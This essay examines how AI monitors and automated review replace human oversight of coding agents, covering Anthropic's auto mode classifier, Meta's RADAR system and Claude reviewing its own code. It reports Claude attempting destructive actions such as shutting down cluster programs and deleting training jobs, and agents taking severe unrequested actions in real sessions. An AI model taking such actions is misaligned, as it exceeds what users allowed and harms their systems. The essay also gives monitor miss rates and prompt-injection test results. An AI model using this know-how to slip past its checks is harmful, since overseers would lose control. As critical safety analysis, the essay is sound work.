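In auto mode, a second AI model checks actions that could do real harm before they run. Routine actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, mostly go ahead without this check. The second model is meant to block actions that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user for a decision. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead.

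This is an unusual form of risk-based routing, because the risky items go to a model and people see only what is left after repeated refusals. At Anthropic, the check once blocked Claude from shutting down programs across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. After blocking an action, the check alerted a person only if Claude chose to ask or kept being refused. In this case and two others the company describes, Claude either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

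Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview for Team plan customers, and recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. On August 7, the company announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that day that the change had taken effect. Enterprise customers and people paying through the API still started with manual prompts, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

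The exceptions lasted about six weeks. According to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default on September 25 for interactive sessions run through other companies' cloud services, and on September 28 for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, on every plan and provider, unless somebody had chosen another setting. On October 22 the company said most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later for Pro, Max and Team customers. Users can still switch back to manual prompts, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

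Over the same months, Anthropic changed what it compared auto mode with. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and presented it as an improvement for people who would otherwise run with no prompts at all. In August, it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Both statements can be true, but a default also applies to careful users who never open the settings, and for them the relevant comparison is still with careful manual approval.

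### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic makes the software check and paid for the study, and it gains when people stop answering prompts. The company reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't make the counts wrong, and small flaws in the method could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But he notes that the software still let through 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's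 security claims.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for people working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has a reason to read the command and knows the project well enough to notice something odd. The testers had nothing at risk and lacked that knowledge. However, they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The size of the two effects is unknown, though having nothing at risk seems to have mattered more.

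The comparison is also with people who clicked out of habit. The vendor did not tell any group to examine every command, or show any group only a few prompts about important things. The result is therefore good evidence against asking everyone to approve everything, as Claude Code used to do, but much weaker evidence against having an attentive person check a few serious actions.

Other tests of the software found different miss rates. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted in employees' sessions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, a range that includes the 11% from the planted commands. These cases cannot be used to measure how well people would have done, because some were included only because an employee refused the action. *Measuring the Permission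 Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than the company had reported.

Anthropic accepted part of the 17% miss rate to keep the work moving, as many reviewers do when a queue builds up. The check takes a quick first look at each action and a slower second look at anything that seems suspicious. The quick look alone missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work. Adding the second look cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions would then trigger about one false alarm instead of 17.

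Most of the refusals at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, could also be false alarms. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the check is effective. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

Outside firms tested the check against deliberate attacks, and Anthropic paid for at least one of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This was mostly due to the models rather than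 auto mode, because with every permission check switched off, only about two of 2,160 attempts on three models (0.09%) succeeded.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The model found severely harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

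These were real projects with real stakes, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many manual and auto mode sessions its systems flagged. If the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain severe harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Auto mode's advantage disappears once its sessions are flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This could happen if longer, more independent sessions trigger more minor alerts. The systems might also flag auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, in which case auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published one.

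Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in those months. Users who kept manual prompts for work on live systems and used auto mode for everything else would have produced the same pattern, even if the two modes' checks were equally good. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and count severe harm across all sessions, flagged or not. Anthropic could have run this comparison while moving customers to the new default.

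Anthropic advises customers to keep human review for some work. In March it wrote that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that people review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, suggests manual prompts for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users can also keep auto mode on but add a human checkpoint before the agent sends code to a shared copy or opens a code change.

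That advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The rejected plans suggest that people push back when they see few items and each one matters. But testers early in their sessions, who had not yet seen many prompts, still approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Careful review probably needs someone who knows the system, has a reason to care about it and can tell from the prompt what the command will do. That person also has to recognise that the work is high-stakes before it starts, or nobody will switch the prompts back on.

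### When more activity cancels a better check

Harm depends on how many dangerous actions get through, which is the number attempted multiplied by the miss rate. If an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions and a person catches 13.6% of them, 8.6 get through on average. If agents attempt 80 and the software catches 89%, 8.8 get through. In this example, the software's catch rate is more than six times the person's, but slightly more harm is done because agents attempt eight times as many dangerous actions.

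The break-even point is the ratio of the two miss rates, which in the experiment is 910/116, or about 7.8. The software therefore reduces harm as long as dangerous attempts grow less than 7.8-fold. The break-even point depends heavily on who was checking before. In the table below, the 50% and 80% rows describe hypothetical reviewers, because nobody has measured careful reviewers on this task.

| Catch rate of the check being replaced | Growth that cancels the gain, if software misses 11% | If software misses 17% |
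|---|---|---|
| 0% (prompts switched off) | 9.1-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 8.6-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.8-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 50% | 4.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 80% | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |

For a single user who changes nothing else, the software check almost certainly lets fewer dangerous attempts through than permission prompts did. If dangerous attempts rise by 25%, as code changes did, 10 become 12.5, and about 1.4 get through instead of 8.6. An agent that works nine times longer between interruptions does not necessarily do nine times as much, because it may finish the same task sooner when it never waits for approval.

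The gain is less certain when people use their freedom from prompts to run more agents. Nobody could answer prompts from the 64 copies of Claude that rewrote Bun, a number far above every figure in the table. Dangerous attempts need not rise in proportion to the number of agents, since a better model should make fewer of them per task and most of those copies were translating files. But an organisation can't tell from the miss rate alone whether it has become safer. It also needs to know how many dangerous actions its agents attempt, and the blocked ones give a partial count. If a check that catches 89% of dangerous actions blocks 89 of them in a month, about 11 others probably got through.

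Organisations can also reduce the harm that each missed action does. Willison would rather run agents without access to data and tools that could cause damage. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A sandbox limits an agent's actions by confining it to a sealed-off part of the computer, and it works equally well whether or not anyone is paying attention. But it takes more upkeep, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine cannot run unless someone opens a hole in the sandbox.

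## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code changes

An agent that runs only safe commands can still write faulty code, so most software companies also have a second person read a change before it merges. This used to be a strict rule at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The company calls a code change a "diff", and Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception".

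The code review team focused on getting people to review sooner. In early 2021, the median change waited only a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter could wait a day. A tool that offered reviewers another change as soon as they finished one raised the number of review actions per day by 17%. A chatbot that reminded people about old changes cut the average wait by 7%. The team worried that speed would encourage people to approve changes without reading them, so it also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change.

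Gains of that size were far too small to keep up once developers had coding agents. In one year, the number of lines in the average change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines for others to review. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Meta doesn't say by how much.

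In May 2026 Meta described its response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). RADAR merges some code changes that only the author has read, and some that no person has read.

### How Meta scores risk

RADAR relies on the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change is to cause a serious fault in live services. Meta developed the score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company held back changes because traffic was high and few engineers were available to fix faults.

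*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains how the score works. Meta traces every severe incident to its cause, so the researchers could label past changes by whether they had led to such an incident. The score then in use was a statistical formula with about a dozen inputs, such as the number of files in the change, whether any of them had been involved in an earlier incident, and how often the author had worked on them. The researchers trained a language model to read a change's title, test plan and code and to output 1 for a change that caused an incident and 0 for one that did not. The score is the probability the model gives to 1. Meta mostly uses the score to rank changes, so a threshold at the 25th percentile admits the quarter with the lowest scores.

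They tested the model on 181,052 changes from one part of the company in 2023, including 305 that had caused severe incidents. The 5% of changes with the highest risk scores included 26.2% of those that caused incidents, and the riskiest half included 88.5%. The ranking is useful but imperfect, since the other 11.5%, about 35 changes, were in the half scored as safest.

During a freeze, Meta used the score to hold back risky changes and merge the rest. Meta (2025) reports that more than 10,000 changes merged during one sensitive period in 2024 with minimal effect on its services. If the score was wrong, a risky change could merge during the freeze, but it had still been through ordinary code review, whereas an error in RADAR can mean that nobody reviews the change.

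### Two changes on their way through RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by what produced them, because each source has its own rules.

| Source of the change | Risk limit | Language model reads each change | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same edit in many places | None | No | Approve the program in advance |
| An AI system that makes one kind of edit in many places | Depends on the source | Yes | Approve the setup, and can object before the merge |
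| An agent following a runbook | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, 20% for others | Yes | Approve the runbook, and can object before the merge |
| A person | Safest 5% by default | Yes | The author decides whether to merge or wait for a colleague |

A runbook is a written procedure that an agent can follow for one kind of maintenance job, such as deleting unused functions. Meta admits a runbook to RADAR only if its earlier changes have merged safely and developers have rarely reverted them. RADAR also checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days, so a runbook that starts causing incidents can lose automatic approval. Each runbook has a daily cap, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes.

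Fixed rules then exclude open-source code, code that needs additional reviewers, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. If a change passes these rules and its risk score is low enough, a language model reads the code. The model looks for signs that the change is safe, such as the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as altered business logic that needs human judgement. Any sign of risk, or a confidence rating below 8 out of 10, sends the change to a person. A change that passes these checks and the automatic tests merges after a set waiting period, during which a person can reject it.

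Suppose an engineer adds a line that records errors in a log. RADAR checks that the author has a suitable job or has made enough recent changes, and belongs to a team with somebody on call to handle faults. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The tests must be in an acceptable state, and the change must not touch a blocklisted file or contain a blocklisted phrase. The language model then reads the change, and by default the change's risk score must be among the lowest 5%. If the change passes, the engineer can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and if the change meets those too, it doesn't need the later review.

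The default limit is therefore tighter for people than for agents with runbooks. A runbook does the same narrow job hundreds of times, so its record gives some indication of how the next attempt will go, whereas an engineer's next change could be almost anything. Organisations within Meta can set their own limits, and one has relaxed its limit for automated changes so far that the language model does most of the sorting.

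The delay before an agent's change merges gives people a chance to object, but they can't review every change. RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 changes in a day. Even a one-minute look at each would take 52 people a full working day.

### Why low incident rates do not settle the question

By the time Meta reported its results, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

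These figures are good evidence that RADAR can pick out safe changes, but much weaker evidence that it reviews them as well as a person would, because the comparison group contains everything RADAR rejected as too risky. In the 2023 test, the safest half of changes had about an eighth of the riskiest half's incident rate even though people reviewed both, so sorting changes by risk can produce that ratio without any difference in review. RADAR's ratio is much lower than an eighth, but its changes also had to pass the rules on sources, authors and files, and a language model had removed any that showed a sign of risk.

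Another problem is that the model behind the score learned from incidents that happened after people had reviewed the code. If reviewers reliably caught the mistakes in some kind of change, those changes would seldom have caused incidents, and the model would have learned to score them as safe. RADAR could then remove human review from the changes where it had been most useful. RADAR's low incident rate suggests that this has not happened on a large scale, but it could still have happened with particular kinds of change.

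Meta calculates the revert and incident rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of those. If the other 38% were never merged, they couldn't have been reverted or caused incidents. Counting only merged changes would then raise the revert rate from a third of the rate for other changes to just over half, and the incident rate from a fiftieth to about a thirty-first. The correction would be smaller if people later approved and merged many of the remaining changes.

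Meta has one piece of evidence that avoids the selection problem. Its experts reviewed the production incidents caused by RADAR's changes and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But they were judging with hindsight, and they probably had few incidents to judge. If other changes cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, and RADAR's changes at a fiftieth of that rate, then RADAR's changes caused about 18 incidents. Even if human reviewers would have missed all 18, they might still catch as many as about 15% of such faults in general. The experts also left out reverts, which are usually far more common than incidents.

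Meta later moved RADAR's risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Meta gives no earlier figure for comparison. The company says safety has not worsened under the wider threshold, but it reports only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,290 changes, combining those from before and after the move. If a fifth of the changes came after the move and had twice the incident rate, the overall rate would rise by only 20% and would still look excellent. Separate rates for the quarter of changes that newly qualified would be much more informative.

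Meta writes that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Meta may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer to close, in which case the reduction was about 77%. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Simple changes would probably have closed faster than average even under human review, so RADAR may not be responsible for all of either reduction.

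### What a fair comparison would look like

Meta could randomly assign changes that pass every RADAR check either to human review before the merge or to merging without it. If developers reverted 1% of the reviewed changes, about 8,000 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 1.5% without human review. Incidents are much rarer, at three or four per 100,000 changes, so detecting even a doubling would take about 700,000 changes in each group.

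Meta could readily run a trial based on reverts. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Some went through the normal process. The others got an additional, recommended reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to merge without approval from that person or another suitable reviewer. They could dismiss the warning by giving a reason. The extra reviewer led to more comments and revisions, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while review time rose by only 0.45%.

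Another, easier option is to compare changes just either side of the threshold, using records Meta already has instead of running an experiment. Under a threshold of 50, a change at the 49th percentile can skip human review and one at the 51st cannot, though their risk is almost the same. Comparing such changes would therefore remove most of the difference in risk. The results would only apply to changes near the threshold, but those matter most when deciding whether to move it.

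Even if RADAR is somewhat worse than people at reviewing safe changes, using it could still reduce the total number of incidents. Suppose that removing human review doubled the incidents from the safest half of changes. To offset that increase on the 2023 figures, reviewers would have to use the time they saved to prevent 13% of the incidents from the riskiest half. It is unknown whether extra attention would prevent that many. The trial by Paraspatki and colleagues found that it lowered risk scores, which is encouraging, but a lower score only predicts fewer incidents. Removing the easy changes should also get the difficult ones reviewed sooner, because waits lengthen steeply as a review queue nears capacity.

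Meta acknowledges many of these limits. It did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and both the eligibility rules and the mix of changes shifted during the rollout. Some faults never become incidents, some reverts are precautionary, and it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused a problem. The results cover changes of low to medium complexity at a company with standard tools and extensive automatic testing, so a firm with less thorough tests should expect worse results. Reviews also teach colleagues how the code works. Meta's analysis of who reviews whose code suggests that RADAR has reduced this learning only slightly so far, but the company warns that this may not last as RADAR handles more changes.

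### How open-source projects review agents' changes

Outsiders can't check Meta's figures because the company has not released the underlying records. Public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, offer a partial substitute. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of changes by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 changes that agents submitted to popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025, so the agents in it are well over a year old.

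*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of the agents' merged changes merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, 9.6% of agents' changes merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. A developer may still have read the agent's code before submitting it, which leaves no trace on GitHub. Project owners and members launched 43.8% of the agents' changes but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones, so some of the fast merges are probably people accepting their own agent's work.

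Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' changes took to be merged or closed, even after Russo controlled for the agent, the size of the change and the project's visible characteristics. Very few projects had anything like RADAR's written rules. Only 7 of 316 had a stated policy on agents' contributions in force when an agent submitted a change.

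Whether people neglect agents' changes depends on which projects the comparison includes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of agents' changes. But in projects with changes from both agents and people, 28.9% of agents' changes and 34.5% of people's had no recorded review. Software wrote many of those projects' reviews. The paper's counts imply that at least one person reviewed 30.1% of agents' changes in these projects and 30.8% of people's, which is practically no difference.

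About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of their comments on changes written by people. Someone who writes such a comment has noticed a problem, but may be directing the agent more than evaluating its code.

More recent records suggest that projects have become less willing to merge agents' work without human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of projects into early 2026. The share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for people's changes, about 14%. However, 40.1% of agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had launched the agent, while 21.5% of human changes were examined only by their author. Agents' changes therefore get more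 independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, but less if the agent is just a tool and the developer is checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The second is more prudent for safety, because a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction is unlikely to notice the mistake in the result.

Reviewers can also do more reviews while paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects up to the second quarter of 2026. Human reviewers left about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. AI changes were also less likely to get a formal review from someone other than the author, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Longer changes or cleaner code could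 explain part of the fall in comments, but reviewers would also leave fewer comments per line if they had three times as much to read.

Pooled acceptance rates can easily mislead. In the AIDev data, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that projects merged 76.8% of agents' closed changes and 82.8% of people's. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks, and separated agents' changes by whether the developer had disclosed the agent's involvement. Projects merged 87.4% of the undisclosed agent changes and 78.9% of the human ones. But within the same project, and after adjusting for size and date, undisclosed agent changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones, and disclosed agent changes were 10.4 points less likely. The undisclosed changes had apparently gone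 mostly to projects that merge nearly everything.

The same caution applies to software reviewers. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the ag 

ents' changes that had comments only from software, and 68.4% of those that had comments only from people. They conclude that software should assist human reviewers instead of replacing them. That may be sound advice, but the gap could also arise because people tend to ignore changes they don't want, which would leave those changes unmerged and with comments only from software. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, which covers 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 projects, found that AI agents' involvement in reviewing was associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

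*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the nearest open-source counterpart to Meta's revert figures. It followed merged changes in the AIDev data for 90 days and found revert rates of 11.5% for people's changes, 6.1% for Codex's, 12.5% for Copilot's and 14.5% for Devin's. These rates are probably too high, because they count any later edit to a change's main file with a message that looks like a revert, even if it undid something else. Codex also had the least review, with records for only 5.4% of its changes, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Its low revert rate is more likely to mean that developers gave it simpler jobs, or used it in projects where they seldom revert anything, than that it wrote more durable code. Since Codex's rate was about half the human one with hardly any recorded review, the choice of changes alone could account for much of RADAR's one-third figure.

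## How Anthropic reviews code that Claude writes

Meta removed human review only from the changes it scored as safest. Anthropic had Claude do most of the reviewing, then decided which changes still needed a human reviewer. It took this approach furthest with Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of that product's code, so the author and the reviewer are usually versions of the same model.

### From a bottleneck in March to 30,000 changes a day

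By March 2026, each Anthropic engineer was producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and code review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers had the same problem, and that reviewers skimmed many of the customers' changes instead of reading them carefully. On March 9, the company released a version of the automatic reviewer it already ran on nearly all its own changes. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15–25.

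An automatic review costs about as much as fifteen minutes of an engineer's time at $60–100 an hour, so price was probably not the main reason for using one. A company can start a thousand automatic reviews at once, but it can't quickly find that many engineers who know its code.

The share of Anthropic's code changes that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the automated reviewer. In one case, the tool flagged a routine-looking, single-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored some bad findings without marking them. The tool did not approve changes, and Anthropic described approval as "still a human call".

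In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company expected its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. If they could not keep up with Claude, human review would limit the pace of AI development, as Amdahl's law predicts.

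Merges then rose much faster. Anthropic keeps much of its code in one large shared repository, which merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The twelvefold increase between the May and September figures may therefore compare a monthly average with a single exceptional day. From May to early September, merges grew about sevenfold.

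Reviewing 30,000 changes a day at 15 minutes each would take more than 900 people working full time. By then, Anthropic was calling source control, the software that stores code and its history, its biggest development bottleneck. Seven people built a replacement in five months. If source control slowed engineers more than review did, human review had probably stopped being the main limit on output.

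### One change from start to finish

Claude Code has its own repositories, separate from the one with 30,000 merges a day. The post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the steps a change to Claude Code goes through.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix how a program displays long file names. Claude makes the change, then runs the tests, builds the program and checks the code for common errors. Another agent reviews the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to review them.

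When the engineer submits the change, automatic tests run on several operating systems, and any failure blocks the merge. Agents search for bugs, other agents vote on each finding, and the reviewer posts those that pass the vote. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge. The code review product Anthropic sells is less strict by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the product's findings neither approve nor block a change.

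A classifier then estimates the risk and sets the number of human approvals required at zero, one or two. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a blog post by the developer paddo (2026), lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These exceptions are sensible because a broken updater could prevent users from receiving the repair, and a bad edit to the test files could weaken the checks on every later change.

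The approved change joins a merge queue, where the tests run again on the latest version of the program with the change added. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. The new code usually starts behind a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off without editing the code. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers who receive the latest version, and later those on the stable version, which is updated less often. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag, write a fix or revert the change.

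Automatic review can also waste effort. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. The engineers who replaced the source control system found that Claude, when told to look for flaws, could push them to over-engineer against hypothetical problems. Skilled people had to decide which objections to ignore, as Willison notes from his own projects and Anthropic's account, so even unlimited automatic review takes some human time.

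### At most one person per change

The Claude Code team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks the number of human approvals per change, the number of human comments, and how long each change waits for a person. It checks the 95th percentile for approvals as well as the median, so that a small group of changes needing many approvals will still show up. The team also treats the rates of reverts and incidents as limits, because it says a rise in them would mean that human time had been moved rather than saved.

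This is a better target than reducing human review regardless of the consequences, but the measures of human time can make careless review look efficient, because a reviewer who approves a change without reading it writes no comments and causes little delay. Meta tried to guard against this by also tracking how long reviewers looked at each change. Anthropic's measures detect careless review only when it leads to a revert or an incident.

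The team's aim counts the author as the one person who sees a change. When Claude writes the code, the author is the person who asked for it, and that person is unlikely to catch a mistaken request, as with agents' changes to open-source projects. The aim would therefore allow most changes to merge without independent human review.

Wang and two coauthors argue that whether a person read the code is an imprecise measure of its safety. They would rather ask what could go wrong and which check, human or automatic, is best suited to catch it. The experiment on permission prompts supports their argument, since people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. But choosing the right check for each kind of fault requires knowing how often each check catches that kind.

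### What the falling revert rate can show

According to Wang, the team merged more than twice as many changes to Claude Code in September 2026 as in June, and the share of those changes it later reverted dropped by over 40%. If the team had simply been letting more bad code through, that share would normally have risen.

The number of reverts probably still went up. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, or 50, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, or 60. When merges double, the number of reverts falls only if the revert rate drops by more than half. The team's limit applies to the rate, but people who use the program are affected by the number of faults. They may accept a few more faults in return for twice as many improvements, but the rate alone can't show whether the improvements outweigh the faults.

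The process also lets engineers deal with a fault without reverting anything. If a new feature fails behind a flag, they can turn the flag off. If Claude can write a fix in minutes, they may prefer to add it and keep the original change. Both are good practice, and both lower the revert rate without reducing the number of faults.

The mix of changes may have shifted too. When code takes little effort to write, it becomes worthwhile to do small jobs that engineers used to put off. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A batch of narrow, similar fixes raises the number of merges and probably lowers the share that are reverted. Claude also changed during this period, as Anthropic released several new models between June and September. Some of the improvement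 could have come from Claude submitting better code for review.

Reverts also miss harm that nobody notices or that develops slowly. A security hole may go unexploited for a year, and a program can become harder to change with each addition without any single addition being worth reverting. The team's other limit, on incidents, catches some serious faults that engineers fix without a revert, but not the faults that nobody notices.

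The team describes its review process as a series of checks that each miss some problems, with fast rollback for problems that get past all of them. This is a convincing defense for visible, reversible faults such as a broken display, but a much weaker one for a leak of private data, because turning off a flag does not get the data back.

Anthropic could test the layers more directly by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many each layer stops, as its vendor did with dangerous commands. The results would show how many faults get through, including those that engineers would not otherwise notice for months. Anthropic would need to remove any surviving faults before release.

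### The bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on old code. The company says in its June report that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, before they reached users. It also says the engineers who wrote this code are among the best in the world at building such systems.

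This is good evidence for adding the automatic reviewer to the existing checks, which missed every one of these bugs. But it is poor evidence for removing human reviewers, because the bugs they caught never caused incidents and so are missing from the sample. The automatic reviewer might have missed many of those. A fair comparison would also include changes that people had corrected before merging.

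A catch rate of one-third would also not keep the number of incidents down for long. If bugs per change stay the same and the reviewer stops a third of those that used to get through, incidents return to their earlier level once the number of changes rises 1.5-fold. Merges to Claude Code more than doubled in about three months. This is only a rough guide, because the incidents in the analysis came from a different product, and both Claude and its reviewer have probably improved since. Still, it suggests that the automatic reviewer needed help from the other layers, or from better code, to keep incidents from increasing.

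According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases are known to test their reviewers so systematically. This method risks gradually fitting the reviewer to old incidents. Its score on incidents that happened after the latest adjustment would be a better guide to how it handles new ones.

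### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

A person who reviews a colleague's code brings different habits and experience. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake.

Suppose each reviewing agent misses 30% of bugs. If their misses are unrelated, about one bug in 400 will get past all five agents. But if a third of each agent's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least one bug in ten will get past all five, and adding more agents with the same blind spot won't catch those bugs. The voting step can cause more misses, because voters with the blind spot may reject a correct finding.

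The blogger paddo makes this objection, with some evidence from five weeks of work. A model from another company sometimes reviewed a change after Claude had. In 45 of 51 of these reviews, the other model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. Claude had passed code that counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and code that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

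These figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs, 12 were of one large change, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The figures also don't include a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. Measuring the benefit of using a different model, rather than just reviewing again, would require giving both models the same changes.

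Results from paddo's coding tests make shared blind spots more plausible, though the tests measured writing code rather than reviewing it. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On a different task, every model failed, so using models from several companies would not remove all shared blind spots.

Anthropic's process partly guards against Claude missing its own mistakes. The agent that reviews a change before submission starts without the author's conversation, so it is less likely to accept the author's mistaken reasoning. Tests can catch errors that reviewers miss, although Claude may have written the tests under the same misunderstanding as the code. People must still approve changes to the riskiest files. These safeguards don't replace a reviewer with different weaknesses, such as another company's model,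 and one call to such a model costs little compared with an engineer's time.

Some developers have already made that addition. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells programmers to read code only if a failure would be disastrous, but also to have a second family of models review the code and to demand evidence for each finding.

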